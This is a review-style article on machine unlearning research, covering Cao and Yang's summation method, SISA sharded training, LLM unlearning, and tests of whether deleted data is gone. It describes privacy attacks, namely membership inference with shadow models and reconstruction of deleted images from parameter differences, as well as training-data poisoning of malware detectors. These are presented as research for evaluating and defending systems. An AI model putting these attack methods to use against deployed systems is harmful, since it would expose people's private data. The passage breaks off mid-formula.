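# Machine Unlearning Research at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy

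## The right to be forgotten and the first unlearning method (2014–2015)

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer reflects chosen training data. Deleting a record from a database doesn't remove its influence from models already trained on it. If a shop erases a customer's purchases, for example, its recommendation system still uses product similarities computed partly from those purchases. In 2015, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, by the Columbia University computer scientists Cao and Yang, named the problem and proposed a first general method for solving it. They presented the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, an annual research conference on computer security and electronic privacy that IEEE, an association of engineers, has held since 1980.

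### Training, retraining and unlearning

During training, a learning algorithm uses data to set a model's parameters, the numbers from which the model computes its predictions. These are word frequencies in a simple spam filter and the weights between units, often millions of them, in a neural network. Training adjusts a neural network's weights in small steps, each of which builds on all the earlier ones.

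Researchers call the data to be removed the forget set and the data that stays the retain set. The obvious remedy is to retrain from scratch, discarding the model and training a new one on the retain set alone. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report for the European Data Protection Board, considers retraining effective and, for small models, practical. Retraining is very expensive for large models, especially when many people ask for deletion, and it only works if the developer still holds the training data.

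Any unlearning method that takes less computation than retraining needs a standard to meet. Training usually starts from random values and reads the data in random order, so the same data can yield many different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared distributions of models. Exact unlearning produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining from scratch would. Approximate unlearning edits the existing model and aims only to come close to that distribution. It takes much less computation, but it may leave residual effects of the data, as *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) points out.

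One way to look for such residues is membership inference, a test for whether a given record was in a model's training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions about their training records than about new ones, and the test uses that difference. Evaluators often count a deletion as successful if the test does no better than chance on the forgotten records. Shrishak considers this unreliable because the test can fail on some models even when no data has been removed.

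### The legal motive

Much of the early pressure for machine unlearning came from European law. In 2010 a Spanish lawyer, Mario Costeja González, complained to Spain's data protection agency that a Google search for his name led to a 1998 newspaper announcement implying that he had been in financial trouble (Margoni, 2014, *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v. Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*). On 13 May 2014 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled in its *Judgment in Case C-131/12* (2014) that a search engine operator is responsible for the personal data it processes from web pages published by others. Under the ruling, a person can ask the operator directly to remove a link from the results for their name, and can go to the authorities if the operator refuses.

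By October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. Cao and Yang cited this figure to show that service providers had reason to take forgetting seriously. By July 2015 the company had received more than a quarter of a million requests, according to Lehigh Engineering's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*.

The ruling concerned links in search results and rested on an EU directive from 1995. In April 2016, a year after the unlearning paper, the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which wrote the right into law in broader terms. Article 17 of the GDPR, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), entitles people to have a "controller" erase personal data about them "without undue delay". A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

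The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds on which a person can invoke the right, including that the data are no longer necessary, that the person has withdrawn consent, and that the organisation processed the data unlawfully. It also lists five exceptions, for matters such as freedom of expression, legal obligations and research in the public interest. During 2025, 32 supervisory authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. Some of these organisations used weak anonymisation instead of deleting data, and several authorities found that organisations struggled to delete data from back-ups. These problems concern ordinary stored files, not trained models.

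Regulators and legal scholars still disagree about whether Article 17 extends to personal data held in a trained model, and Grasshoff and colleagues collect the main positions. The European Data Protection Board holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. CNIL, the French data protection authority, accepts that the very high cost of retraining can justify refusing a request. Some legal scholars argue instead that Article 17 entitles a person to full retraining, because they see no other method with a proven guarantee. Much of this disagreement is about cost. An organisation that could remove one person's record exactly, in a second of computing time, would have little ground for refusing a request because of the expense.

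### Polluted data and wrong recommendations

Cao and Yang wanted systems to be able to forget data for privacy and other reasons. They wanted a system to remove a piece of data along with its "lineage", their word for everything the system derives from it, including statistics, models and the models' predictions. To illustrate the privacy risk, they cited a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. Earlier researchers had shown that an attacker with access to the model and some demographic facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy.

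Their second reason was security, because an attacker can corrupt a malware or spam detector by slipping crafted examples into its training data. In one earlier attack, fake network traffic stopped a worm detector called PolyGraph from generating useful signatures. After finding the polluted records, an operator has to remove their influence before the detector is safe to use again. Researchers later ran harder tests, on neural networks, of whether unlearning could do this.

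The third reason was usability, and the example came from their own laboratory. A colleague lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show "Jeopardy!". The colleague's phone then kept showing him news about the show, even after he had deleted the search from his history.

Cao and Yang proposed two measures for judging a system that forgets. Completeness is the percentage of test inputs for which the unlearned system and a retrained system give the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. Timeliness is how much faster unlearning is than retraining.

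### Subtracting a record from stored sums

The method computes the model only from a small number of stored sums over the training data. It draws on statistical query learning, a framework in which an algorithm submits a function and receives an estimate of the function's average over the whole training set, without seeing individual records. Algorithms of this kind can take this summation form. Examples include linear regression and the chi-squared test, which developers use to select the most informative features.

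The simplest case is an algorithm that fixes all its queries before it starts. There is then a set list of *m* functions, g₁ to gₘ. For each function gₖ, the system adds up the values over all training records:

Gₖ = Σ gₖ(xᵢ, lᵢ), over all records i

Here xᵢ is a record and lᵢ is its label, such as "spam". A learning step, Learn(G₁, …, Gₘ), produces the model, and the system saves the sums with it. To forget a record xₚ with label lₚ, the system computes the record's term gₖ(xₚ, lₚ) for each sum Gₖ, subtracts it, and runs the learning step again on the new sums.

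The proof that this equals retraining is short. A sum over all records, less the term for record p, is the sum over all the other records:

Gₖ − gₖ(xₚ, lₚ) = Σ gₖ(xᵢ, lᵢ), over all records i except p

Retraining from scratch on the retain set would compute the right-hand side and pass it to the same learning step. The inputs are the same in both cases, so the resulting model is too. Retraining must process every remaining record, while subtraction changes only *m* sums regardless of the data set's size, so the time saved grows in proportion to the amount of training data. The operator must still have the record at the time of forgetting, because the terms to subtract are computed from it.

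For example, Naive Bayes, a classic algorithm for spam filters, scores an email by combining the overall share of emails that are spam with how often each word in the email appears in spam, treating the words as independent. These quantities are all ratios of counts, and a count is a sum in which each record that qualifies adds 1 and every other record adds 0.

If 400 of 1,000 training emails are spam and 120 of those contain the word "prize", the filter estimates the frequency of "prize" in spam as 120/400, or 30%, and the share of spam as 400/1,000, or 40%. If the operator then has to forget one of those 120 emails, every count that included it falls by one, so the frequency becomes 119/399 and the share of spam becomes 399/999. For words that were not in the forgotten email, only the denominator changes, so the frequency of a word that appeared in 80 of the spam emails goes from 80/400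 to 80/399. Training a new filter on the remaining 999 emails would give exactly these fractions.

Cao and Yang's printed formula for the share of spam keeps the old total in the denominator, which would give 399/1,000 instead of the 399/999 that retraining gives. The slip doesn't affect classification if every label's share has the same denominator, because the filter only compares labels.

### Algorithms that learn in rounds

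Many algorithms cannot fix their queries in advance. For example, k-means clustering, which sorts data points into *k* groups, starts with *k* randomly chosen centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The sums it queries in each round depend on where the centres were after the previous round. Support vector machines, which classify data by fitting a boundary, also learn in rounds, as does gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. If the forgotten record changed the first round, every later round might have gone differently without it, so a single subtraction cannot undo its effect.

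Cao and Yang proposed continuing from the old result, since removing one record usually changes the final state only slightly. Suppose a k-means cluster holds 50 points on a line and their positions add up to 200, so the centre is at 4. Forgetting a point at position 9 leaves 49 points with a sum of 191, and the centre moves to about 3.9. The algorithm then checks whether this adjusted state is stable. If some point is now nearer to a different centre, the rounds continue from there on the retain set until nothing moves. This should take far fewer rounds than starting over.

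How complete the result is depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms, including support vector machines, can converge to only one final state, so resuming from the adjusted state must give the same result as retraining. Others, such as k-means, can converge to several. For these, Cao and Yang called unlearning complete if the algorithm could have started from the adjusted state, because some retraining run could then have started there and reached the same result. They conceded that unlearning may be incomplete if the algorithm could never start from the adjusted state, fails to converge, or converges to a state that no retraining would reach, but they expected such cases to be rare.

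The condition for k-means is weaker than exact unlearning. It requires only that retraining could have produced the model, whereas exact unlearning requires each possible model to be as likely as it would be under retraining. An algorithm that always resumes near its old solution tends to end near it, and the forgotten record helped determine that solution.

Bourtoule and colleagues raised a more damaging objection. They argued that when each query depends on the previous ones, the approach diverges without bound unless the number of queries is small, and training a deep neural network takes a great many. They also knew of no efficient way to put such networks into statistical query form. The objection stands on this point, because although Cao and Yang counted gradient descent among the algorithms their approach covers, they offered no bound on how far the resumed model might drift and tested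 no systems that contained a neural network. Bourtoule and colleagues developed an alternative, SISA training, which confines each record to one of several separately trained models from the outset.

### Four test systems

Cao and Yang tried their approach on four existing systems. LensKit is an open-source recommendation engine that websites use to suggest films, books and conference talks. Zozzle detects malicious JavaScript. Its code is closed, so they used an independent re-implementation. The third system filters spam from posts on a social network, and the fourth, PJScan, detects malicious PDF files. Adding unlearning took between 21 and 302 lines of code, less than 1% of each system.

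| System | Retraining | Unlearning | Speed-up | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LensKit | 4 min 56 s | 45 s | 6.57 | 100% |
| Zozzle | 1 day 2 hours | 987 ms | about 95,000 | 100% |
| Social-network spam filter | 30 min | 21.5 ms | about 84,000 | 99.4% |
| PJScan | 157 ms | 156 ms | 1 | 100% |

The malware detector Zozzle selects features with a chi-squared test and classifies scripts with naive Bayes, both of which can be computed from counts. Cao and Yang trained it on nine tenths of a dataset drawn from 142,350 malware samples and the 10,000 most popular websites. To simulate an attack, they injected five misleading features into samples amounting to 10% of the training set. The share of malware that Zozzle caught fell from 93.1% to 37.8%, and unlearning restored it to 93.1%. Unlearning was about 95,000 times faster than retraining when forgetting a single sample. It takes longer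 as the number of samples to forget grows, and retraining is faster once that number passes 63% of the training set.

The speed-up for LensKit was much smaller. Its recommendations depend on the similarity between every pair of items, which Cao and Yang rewrote in terms of a few sums over users' ratings. Forgetting one rating changes that user's average, which affects the sums for the other items the user has rated, and the system then has to update the whole table of similarities. In theory the speed-up should be proportional to the number of users, but most users had rated few of the films, so retraining took far less computation than the theory assumed. The speed-up rose with the size of the data, from 4.51 times with 100,000 ratings to 6.57 times with 10 million.

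The spam filter's decision tree does not fit the summation form, so Cao and Yang used an existing algorithm that updates a tree step by step and fed it the polluted posts again with the opposite labels. This unlearning is approximate because the tree learns to offset the bad examples rather than having them subtracted. Polluting 1.75% of the training data had cut the share of spam caught from 99.1% to 17.6%. Unlearning brought it back to 98.5%, and the repaired filter agreed with the original on 99.4% of test posts.

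PJScan's running time did not improve because the data set was tiny. It had only 65 PDF files, half of them for training, so starting and shutting down the program took nearly all of the 157 milliseconds. The number of training rounds fell from 42 to an average of 2.4, which might have reduced the running time on a larger data set.

All the completeness figures in the table measure whether models make the same predictions, which is a weaker property than being identical. Two spam filters can classify every test message the same way even if one is slightly more confident about a particular message, and membership inference relies on such differences. The evidence is stronger for LensKit and Zozzle. In LensKit, the item similarities after unlearning matched those after retraining to within one millionth, a difference Cao and Yang attributed to rounding, and an attack that had previously revealed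 a user's added rating found nothing after unlearning. In Zozzle, the selected features and stored probabilities matched those of a detector that had never seen the polluted data. PJScan's 100% figure is based on its detection rate being restored on about thirty test files.

Cao and Yang acknowledged that their method leaves some problems unsolved. Someone must first identify the records to forget, which is easy for a user with a private photograph but hard for an operator who notices only that a detector has become worse. Unlearning also does not protect the data that stays in the system. Verification remained future work. Lehigh Engineering reported that a four-year, $1.2 million grant from the US National Science Foundation would fund, among other things, statistical tests of whether a system has really lost the unwanted data.

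In 2025 the symposium gave the paper a Test of Time Award. SoS-VO's *CyLab Faculty Earn Two 'Test of Time' Awards* says the award dates from 2019 and honours earlier symposium papers with a lasting effect on security and privacy research and practice. Columbia Computer Science's *Four Professors Recognized with Test of Time Awards* attributes the paper's award to the concept of machine unlearning, the idea that a model should be able to forget specific data on request without retraining from scratch, and does not mention the summation method.

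## SISA training for neural networks (2019–2025)

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training lets a model's operator delete a record later by repeating only a small part of the training. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed it in 2019 for neural networks, for which Cao and Yang's stored sums did not work. They presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021.

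### Why subtraction fails

A neural network learns by gradient descent. At each step, the training program draws a small random batch of records, perhaps 32, works out how each weight should change to reduce the error on that batch, and moves the weights slightly in that direction:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η × (gradient of the error on batch Bₜ, computed at wₜ)

Here wₜ is the weights after *t* steps, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Each gradient depends on the current weights, so a record in the first batch affects all the later steps, as in the other algorithms that learn in rounds.

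Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each record in turn. A record of 8 moves it to 4, and a second record of 4 leaves it there. To forget the 8, an operator might subtract the step of 4 that it caused, which gives 0. But training on the second record alone would have moved the weight halfway from 0 to 4, giving 2. In a model this small, the operator can work out the right correction. For a deep network, Bourtoule and colleagues knew of no efficient way to measure one record's effect on the weights. Randomness in training makes this harder, since the order of the batches changes with every pass through the data, and processors working in parallel may finish in a different order each time.

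### The definition and two rejected substitutes

Definition III.1 of the SISA paper puts the standard for exact unlearning into symbols. Let D be a data set without the record dᵤ, and let D′ = D ∪ {dᵤ} be the same data set with it. The definition compares two distributions:

- 𝔻_M, the distribution of models that a training method M produces by learning from D′ and then unlearning dᵤ
- 𝔻_real, the distribution of models that M produces by learning from D alone

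The method achieves unlearning when 𝔻_M = 𝔻_real. This is a property of the procedure, so a provider can't demonstrate it by showing the new weights, because different data sets can lead to the same weights. The definition assumes an honest provider, and proving that the provider carried out the deletion is a separate problem.

Bourtoule and colleagues argued that differential privacy does not replace unlearning, because the definition of unlearning requires that a deleted record have no influence on the model. Differential privacy only limits that influence. It guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so a small ε means that no record has much influence. Removing the influence entirely would require ε = 0, where replacing a record never changes the distribution of models. Replacing all the records one by one would then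 leave the distribution unchanged too, so the model would have learned nothing from its data.

They rejected certified removal for similar reasons. In this method, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2019, the operator corrects the weights in a single calculated step and relies on random noise to mask the small remaining error. The guarantee is again probabilistic, and the method works best for simple models such as linear regression. Extending it to neural networks requires either features learned from public data, which the guarantee doesn't cover, or differentially private training.

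### Shards, slices and votes

SISA limits which models a record can influence, so the developer does not have to measure that influence. The developer divides the training data at random into S shards, with each record in exactly one shard, and trains a separate constituent model on each. The guarantee is simple because the constituent models exchange no information during training, so a record can affect only the model for its own shard.

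The developer then divides each shard into R slices and trains the constituent model in stages. The first stage uses slice 1, the second uses slices 1 and 2, and so on until the last stage uses the whole shard. The developer saves the weights after every stage. Each stage makes fewer passes through its data so that the total training time stays the same as without slicing.

To make a prediction, the system gives the input to all the constituent models and takes a majority vote. It can instead average the models' confidence scores for each answer, which keeps information about their second-ranked answers. Bourtoule and colleagues tried training a further model to decide which constituents to rely on, but it improved accuracy only modestly and would need retraining if someone deleted any of its training data.

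cleverhans' *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a blog post that explains the method, takes a training set of one million records as its example. With 20 shards of 50 slices, each shard has 50,000 records and each slice has 1,000. Suppose a user asks the provider to delete a record in slice 30 of shard 7. The provider deletes the record, loads the weights saved after stage 29, and repeats stages 30 to 50 without it. The new weights replace the saved ones from those stages, which the record had influenced. The other 19 constituent models stay as they are.

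### The arithmetic of a deletion

Sharding alone makes this deletion 20 times faster than full retraining, because it involves only one twentieth of the data. The saving from slicing depends on which slice holds the record. Stage *j* trains on *j* slices, so the 50 stages together process 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 slices. Repeating stages 30 to 50 processes 840 of them, or 66% of the shard's training. The whole deletion takes about 3.3% of the work of full retraining, a speed-up of about 30 times.

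In the best case, the record is in the last slice and the provider repeats only the final stage. With R = 50 slices, that stage processes 50 of the 1,275 slices processed across all stages, counting repeats, so slicing speeds up retraining by a further factor of (R+1)/2 = 25.5. The average gain is much smaller because the late stages take the most computation and nearly every deletion requires repeating them. For a record in a random slice, retraining takes an expected (2R+1)/(3R) of the computation needed to train the shard from scratch. The average speed-up is therefore 3R/(2R+1), which is about 1.49 for 50 slices and stays below 1.5 however many slices are used.

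These figures are for a single request. If a provider handles K requests together, each shard is unaffected with probability (1 − 1/S)^K, so the expected number of shards to retrain is S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K). With 20 shards, a batch of eight requests affects 20(1 − 0.95⁸) ≈ 6.7 shards on average. The gain from sharding therefore drops from 20-fold for a single request to about threefold, compared with retraining the whole model once for all eight.

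Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit of SISA's usefulness at three deletion requests per shard in a batch. With 20 shards, that is 60 requests, which affect about 19 shards on average, so SISA takes nearly as much computation as retraining everything. They considered this limit acceptable because data from Google suggested that deletion requests concern only about one record in a million.

### Speed and accuracy

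The main experiments used 20 shards of 50 slices each. Purchase is a set of 250,000 shopping records, SVHN contains about 600,000 images of digits, and ImageNet contains 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Mini-ImageNet is a tenth the size of ImageNet and has 100 categories. The speed-ups are based on the number of training samples that the provider has to reprocess. Tests on a workstation had shown that training time is proportional to this number.

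| Data set | Requests in the batch | Expected shards affected | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 4 | 3.7 | 8.01 | 16.7 points |
| Purchase | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63 | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45 | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36 | 19.45 points (top-5) |

The number of unlearning requests explains most of the differences in speed-up. The requests always covered about 0.003% of the data set, so larger data sets had more requests and more affected shards. For the same type of network, the speed-up was 8.01x with four requests on Mini-ImageNet and 1.36x with 39 requests on ImageNet.

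The accuracy losses have a different cause, which is that sharding can leave each model with too few examples per category. Dividing ImageNet into 20 shards leaves each model about 64 photographs per category, while an SVHN model still has about 3,000 images of each digit. An ordinary network reached 92.87% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the right category was among its five best guesses for that share of images. Averaging the models' confidence instead of counting votes only reduced the mean accuracy loss from 16.14 to 11.77 points. Even on the easy data sets, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over 5 points.

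Transfer learning, which adapts a model already trained on other data to a new task, recovered much more of the lost accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet and then adapted it with SISA to CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small images in 100 categories. With 10 shards, top-5 accuracy was less than 1 percentage point below that of a single model, and top-1 accuracy, which counts only the best guess, was about 4 points below. They didn't show that transfer learning repairs the loss on ImageNet itself. The guarantee also covers only the data used for adaptation, so removing an ImageNet photograph would still mean retraining the original network. They had criticised certified removal for much the same weakness.

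Slicing did not reduce accuracy, but it requires more storage. Twenty shards of 50 slices require 1,000 saved sets of weights. If each set takes 100 megabytes, storing them all costs about $2.60 a month at the Google Cloud price quoted in the paper ($0.026 per gigabyte). Renting the cheapest graphics processor cost $0.25 an hour, so the researchers considered it worthwhile to use more storage to save computing time. They added that many developers already save weights regularly during training.

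A provider that knows which users are likely to request deletion can reduce retraining further by grouping their records in a few small shards. The researchers simulated a company with customers in three countries, one of which had 10% of the data and a deletion rate five to ten times as high as the others. Grouping reduced expected retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%. The researchers warned that grouping could also make predictions less fair, because people whom a model treats badly may be the most likely to ask for deletion.

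### Deletions chosen after seeing the model

Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that SISA's guarantee holds only if people choose their deletions without regard to the published model, an assumption that its definition leaves unstated. In practice, people may react to the model. For instance, if security researchers show that it exposes a particular group, many members of that group may ask for deletion.

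This matters because the provider randomly divides the data into shards once and keeps that division. Predictions reveal something about which record is in which shard, so people who react to predictions may remove records in a pattern that depends on the division. Retraining from scratch would draw a new random division that doesn't depend on which records were removed.

Gupta and colleagues proved the point with a simple case. A data set contains two copies of every record and is split into three shards. The model trained on each shard memorises its records and gives a blank answer for anything else. The majority vote is right when the two copies are in different shards, which happens for two thirds of the pairs. Someone then deletes every record the system classifies correctly. The remaining pairs each have both copies in the same shard, so the system gets every remaining record wrong.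 A system retrained on those records would again get about two thirds of them right. If 10 pairs remain, the chance that retraining would put both copies together in every pair is 1 in 3¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049.

They also tested SISA on neural networks, using three standard image datasets and either two or six shards. An attacker with access to the constituent models guessed that each training record belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about the record's correct label, then deleted the records it had assigned to half of the shards. If the models were retrained from scratch, those for the targeted shards would be less accurate than the others half the time. After SISA unlearning on CIFAR-10 with six shards, they were less accurate in 89–95% of 300 trials, even though the attacker had guessed the right shard for only 30% of records, compared with 17% by chance.

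This refutes the guarantee for deletions chosen in response to the model. However, the attack was extreme, removing about half of the training data, and it did not recover any deleted record. Deterministic methods don't have this flaw, and neither do methods that draw their random numbers after the deletion request arrives, including the certified removal that the SISA paper had rejected.

The proposed repair uses differential privacy to hide the division into shards instead of the training records. Each shard draws its records independently, so a record may be in several shards or in none. The provider keeps the constituent models secret and adds noise to their votes. Deletion requests can then depend on the division only through the noisy answers, which reveal little about it, so the division works almost as well as a newly drawn one. Gupta and colleagues proved that, under these conditions,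 a guarantee for deletions fixed in advance extends in slightly weaker form to deletions chosen in response to the answers.

The repair is expensive to use. Every answer reveals a little about the division, and the provider has to retrain everything with a new one after this many answers:

ε² / (8 ε′² ln(1/δ)), rounded down

Here ε is the total leakage allowed, ε′ is the leakage from one answer, and δ is a small permitted probability of failure. With ε = 0.5, ε′ = 0.001 and δ = one in a million, the limit is 2,261 answers, which a popular service could reach in seconds. The researchers acknowledged that the constants in their theorems rarely give useful guarantees in realistic settings. They also found that adding noise during training defeated their own attack, even at levels too low for the theorems to apply, though other attacks might still work. On CIFAR-10 with six shards, the noise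 lowered accuracy after deletion from 50.7% to 45.5%.

*Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that even the stricter definition is too weak. It describes an algorithm that satisfies the definition for deletions chosen in response to the model but still exposes deleted records in what it publishes afterwards. Its solution requires differential privacy for the records themselves, a guarantee that the SISA paper set aside.

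### Exact unlearning on small devices

SISA trades storage for speed, so it suits data centres better than phones, sensors or satellites. *Edge Unlearning is Not "on Edge"!* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, adapted exact unlearning to devices with little memory and power. Data reaches these devices in rounds, and the paper's system, CAUSE, saves models from different rounds so that retraining can start from one that predates the deleted data.

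CAUSE has four parts:

- **Grouping by user.** All the data that a user contributes in a round goes into one shard, so a request from that user affects few models.
- **Pruning.** CAUSE removes 70% of each model's less important parameters. In tests on four networks this made the files 59–69% smaller and cost at most 2.7 points of accuracy.
- **Replacement.** When memory is full, CAUSE chooses which saved model to overwrite by moving through the memory in jumps that follow the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). Some old models therefore survive, which helps when a user deletes old data. This required 7% less retraining than overwriting models at random.
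- **Fewer shards over time.** The number of shards falls gradually towards half the original number, so later models learn from more data.

The experiments simulated 100 users on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for AI applications, with 2 gigabytes of memory for training. After ten rounds, CAUSE had retrained on 9.23% as many samples as SISA. With 16 shards, CAUSE used about a quarter as much energy as SISA, averaged over four networks, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.68%, compared with 36.02% for SISA. With a single shard, both had an accuracy of about 70%.

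Much of this advantage comes from the kind of request tested. SISA spreads records evenly, so a user who deletes many records at once affects many shards. In these experiments, adding shards increased SISA's retraining instead of reducing it. When Xia and colleagues replaced CAUSE's grouping by user with an even division, its retraining also increased with the number of shards. They also described SISA as keeping only the latest model for each shard, although its slicing saves earlier ones. The results show that a provider should divide data according to the requests it expects, but they are less reliable as a comparison between CAUSE and SISA with slicing. CAUSE also keeps the same division from one request to the next, so the objection about deletions chosen in response to the model seems to apply to it too.

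### Exact methods and language models

Developers pretrain large language models on enormous text collections, then fine-tune them on smaller data sets. Nobody has yet shown an exact method that can efficiently delete individual records from the pretraining data of a leading model. The review *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) considers SISA-style approaches rarely practical for modern language models because they need specialised training and much more storage. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) adds that every constituent model must run for each answer. Using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion, but it also means training more models, each on less data.

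*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most attempts have therefore dealt with fine-tuning. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) fine-tunes a separate model for each client or group of documents and merges up to 2,500 of them into one. Unlearning with this method takes up to 250 times less computation than with other merging methods. Like SISA with transfer learning, it does not unlearn the pretraining data.

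*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies isolation within a single language model. Data owners train separate components, called experts, on their own data sets, and the finished model can run with or without any of them. Leaving out an expert removes its whole data set without further training. Deleting a single document would still require retraining the expert that learned from it, whether that is a data owner's expert or the general expert trained on public data.

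*Unlearning at Scale* (2025) avoids shards by keeping a precise log of training, including the order of the data, and replaying the run from a saved point with the unwanted text left out. On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the replay matched the intended result bit for bit. These tests ran on single processors under tightly controlled conditions, whereas developers train leading models on many processors at once. Replay saves a lot of work if the unwanted text appeared late in training. According to the paper, a developer would probably have to repeat nearly the whole run for a large request scattered through the data.

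## Tests of whether the data is really gone (2021–2026)

Exact unlearning does not limit what someone can learn by comparing the new model with the old one. Most approximate methods have no guarantee, so their developers rely on tests. Researchers have found that comparing the two models can leak information, that some tests are flawed, and that some effects of deleted data survive unlearning. They have also asked how anyone outside a company could check its deletions.

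### Comparing the model before and after

When a company replaces its model after a deletion request, users can compare the old and new versions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, showed that this comparison can reveal whether the company trained on a particular record, such as a patient's file, and then deleted it. Their attacker already has the record and can query both versions and see the confidence scores, but not the parameters. If the model concerns a particular disease, the attacker may learn that the patient has it.

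The attacker trains a "shadow" model on similar data to imitate the target, then retrains it many times, leaving out a different record each time. For each omitted record, they collect the shadow model's scores for it before and after its removal. They do the same for records that were never in the training data, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then give the classifier the target model's before-and-after scores for the record in question.

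Chen and colleagues measured success by the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random deleted record above a random record that was never in the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. For a decision tree trained on income data, ordinary membership inference on the original model scored 0.497, while comparing the two versions scored 0.882. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.548 to 0.719. Comparing versions of a small network that classifies handwritten digits scored only 0.511, so the leak depends heavily on the model.

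The researchers retrained all these models from scratch, so the leak can occur even with exact unlearning. The definition of exact unlearning doesn't limit how much the new model may differ from the old one, and the attack uses that difference.

The attack was weaker against SISA with five shards, probably because averaging the constituent models' scores dilutes the effect of a single record. Deleting records in groups also weakened the attack. For one logistic regression model, removing 0.2% of the data at once lowered the attack's AUC from 0.972 to 0.842. Batching deletion requests therefore saves computation and leaks less information, but the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay.

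Chen and colleagues also tried four defences. Publishing only the highest confidence score barely helped. Publishing only the predicted label brought the attack close to chance, though they warned that attackers can largely reconstruct the hidden scores from labels. Temperature scaling, which makes a network's scores less extreme, cut the attack's AUC for logistic regression from about 0.97 to between 0.61 and 0.65. Training with differential privacy cut it to about 0.5, but such training usually makes a model less accurate.

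That attacker needed the record in advance. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, a paper at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, reconstructed deleted images without having them. Their attacker is the cloud company that hosts the model and so holds the parameters of both versions. The attack starts by subtracting one set from the other:

∇* = θ − θᵤ

Here θ and θᵤ are the parameters before and after unlearning. Because training moves the parameters along the gradients of the records, the difference ∇* approximates the gradient of the deleted image. The attacker takes a placeholder image, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts its pixels until that gradient points in the same direction as ∇*. A penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels keeps the result looking like a photograph.

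The attack recovered recognisable objects and animals when the developer had unlearned an image approximately, with a single gradient step. After full retraining, the recovered images were unclear because the randomness of training obscures the gradient, though some were recognisable when the training set was very small, for example eight images. The set-up favoured the attacker because the developer had fine-tuned the model on the private images for only one pass, and more passes made the recovered images worse.

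A user who sees only the model's predictions could still find out which class the deleted data came from. The user prepares ten probe images per class that the original model classifies with near-total confidence and submits them to the new model. The class whose confidence falls most is probably the class of the deleted data. Hu and colleagues tested this on ten classes, removing about five of the 50 or so images in a class each time. The attack identified the right class nine times after approximate unlearning and three times after retraining. When the developer removed the whole class, the attack was right ten times after approximate unlearning and nine times after retraining.

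Hu and colleagues concluded that their three defences work only by greatly reducing the model's accuracy, but their averages are less discouraging. Adding enough noise to blur the recovered images left the model with 93% of its previous accuracy, and pruning 80% of its parameters left it with 83%. Fine-tuning on 100 additional images blurred the recovered images about as much and raised accuracy to 117% of its previous level. Fine-tuning may therefore be a practical defence against this attack for developers with spare data.

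People who never asked for deletion can also lose privacy. Chen and colleagues found only a small effect on them, with an AUC below 0.6, but later attacks target them directly. In *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), the attacker is a user who requests a deletion to compare the models from before and after it and identify other people's records. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) introduces a test that sorts records into forgotten, retained and unseen. It shows that unlearning can make retained records easier to identify, based on experiments with five unlearning algorithms and six data sets.

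### Averages that hide exposed records

Unlearning is usually judged successful when membership inference does no better than chance on the forget set. That accuracy is an average over many records. If a test identifies 10 of 1,000 forgotten records with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest, its accuracy will be about 50.5%, which looks like successful unlearning even though ten people are fully exposed.

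The usual tests also apply one rule to every record, even though some records are harder to learn than others. A model may give an ordinary photograph of a dog 99% confidence whether or not it trained on it. It may give an odd photograph 30% if it never trained on it and 60% after incomplete unlearning. A rule that flags everything above 80% would miss the odd photograph, but a threshold set for that photograph would flag 60% as far too high.

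Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built such a rule for each record. They trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and had each one unlearn 40 different sets of 200 images from a single class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. Half of these served as shadow models. For each of the 5,000 images in the class, the researchers found 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it. They fitted a bell curve to each group's scores and computed the probability that a new model had once trained on the image:

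p = f_unlearned(s) / (f_unlearned(s) + f_unseen(s))

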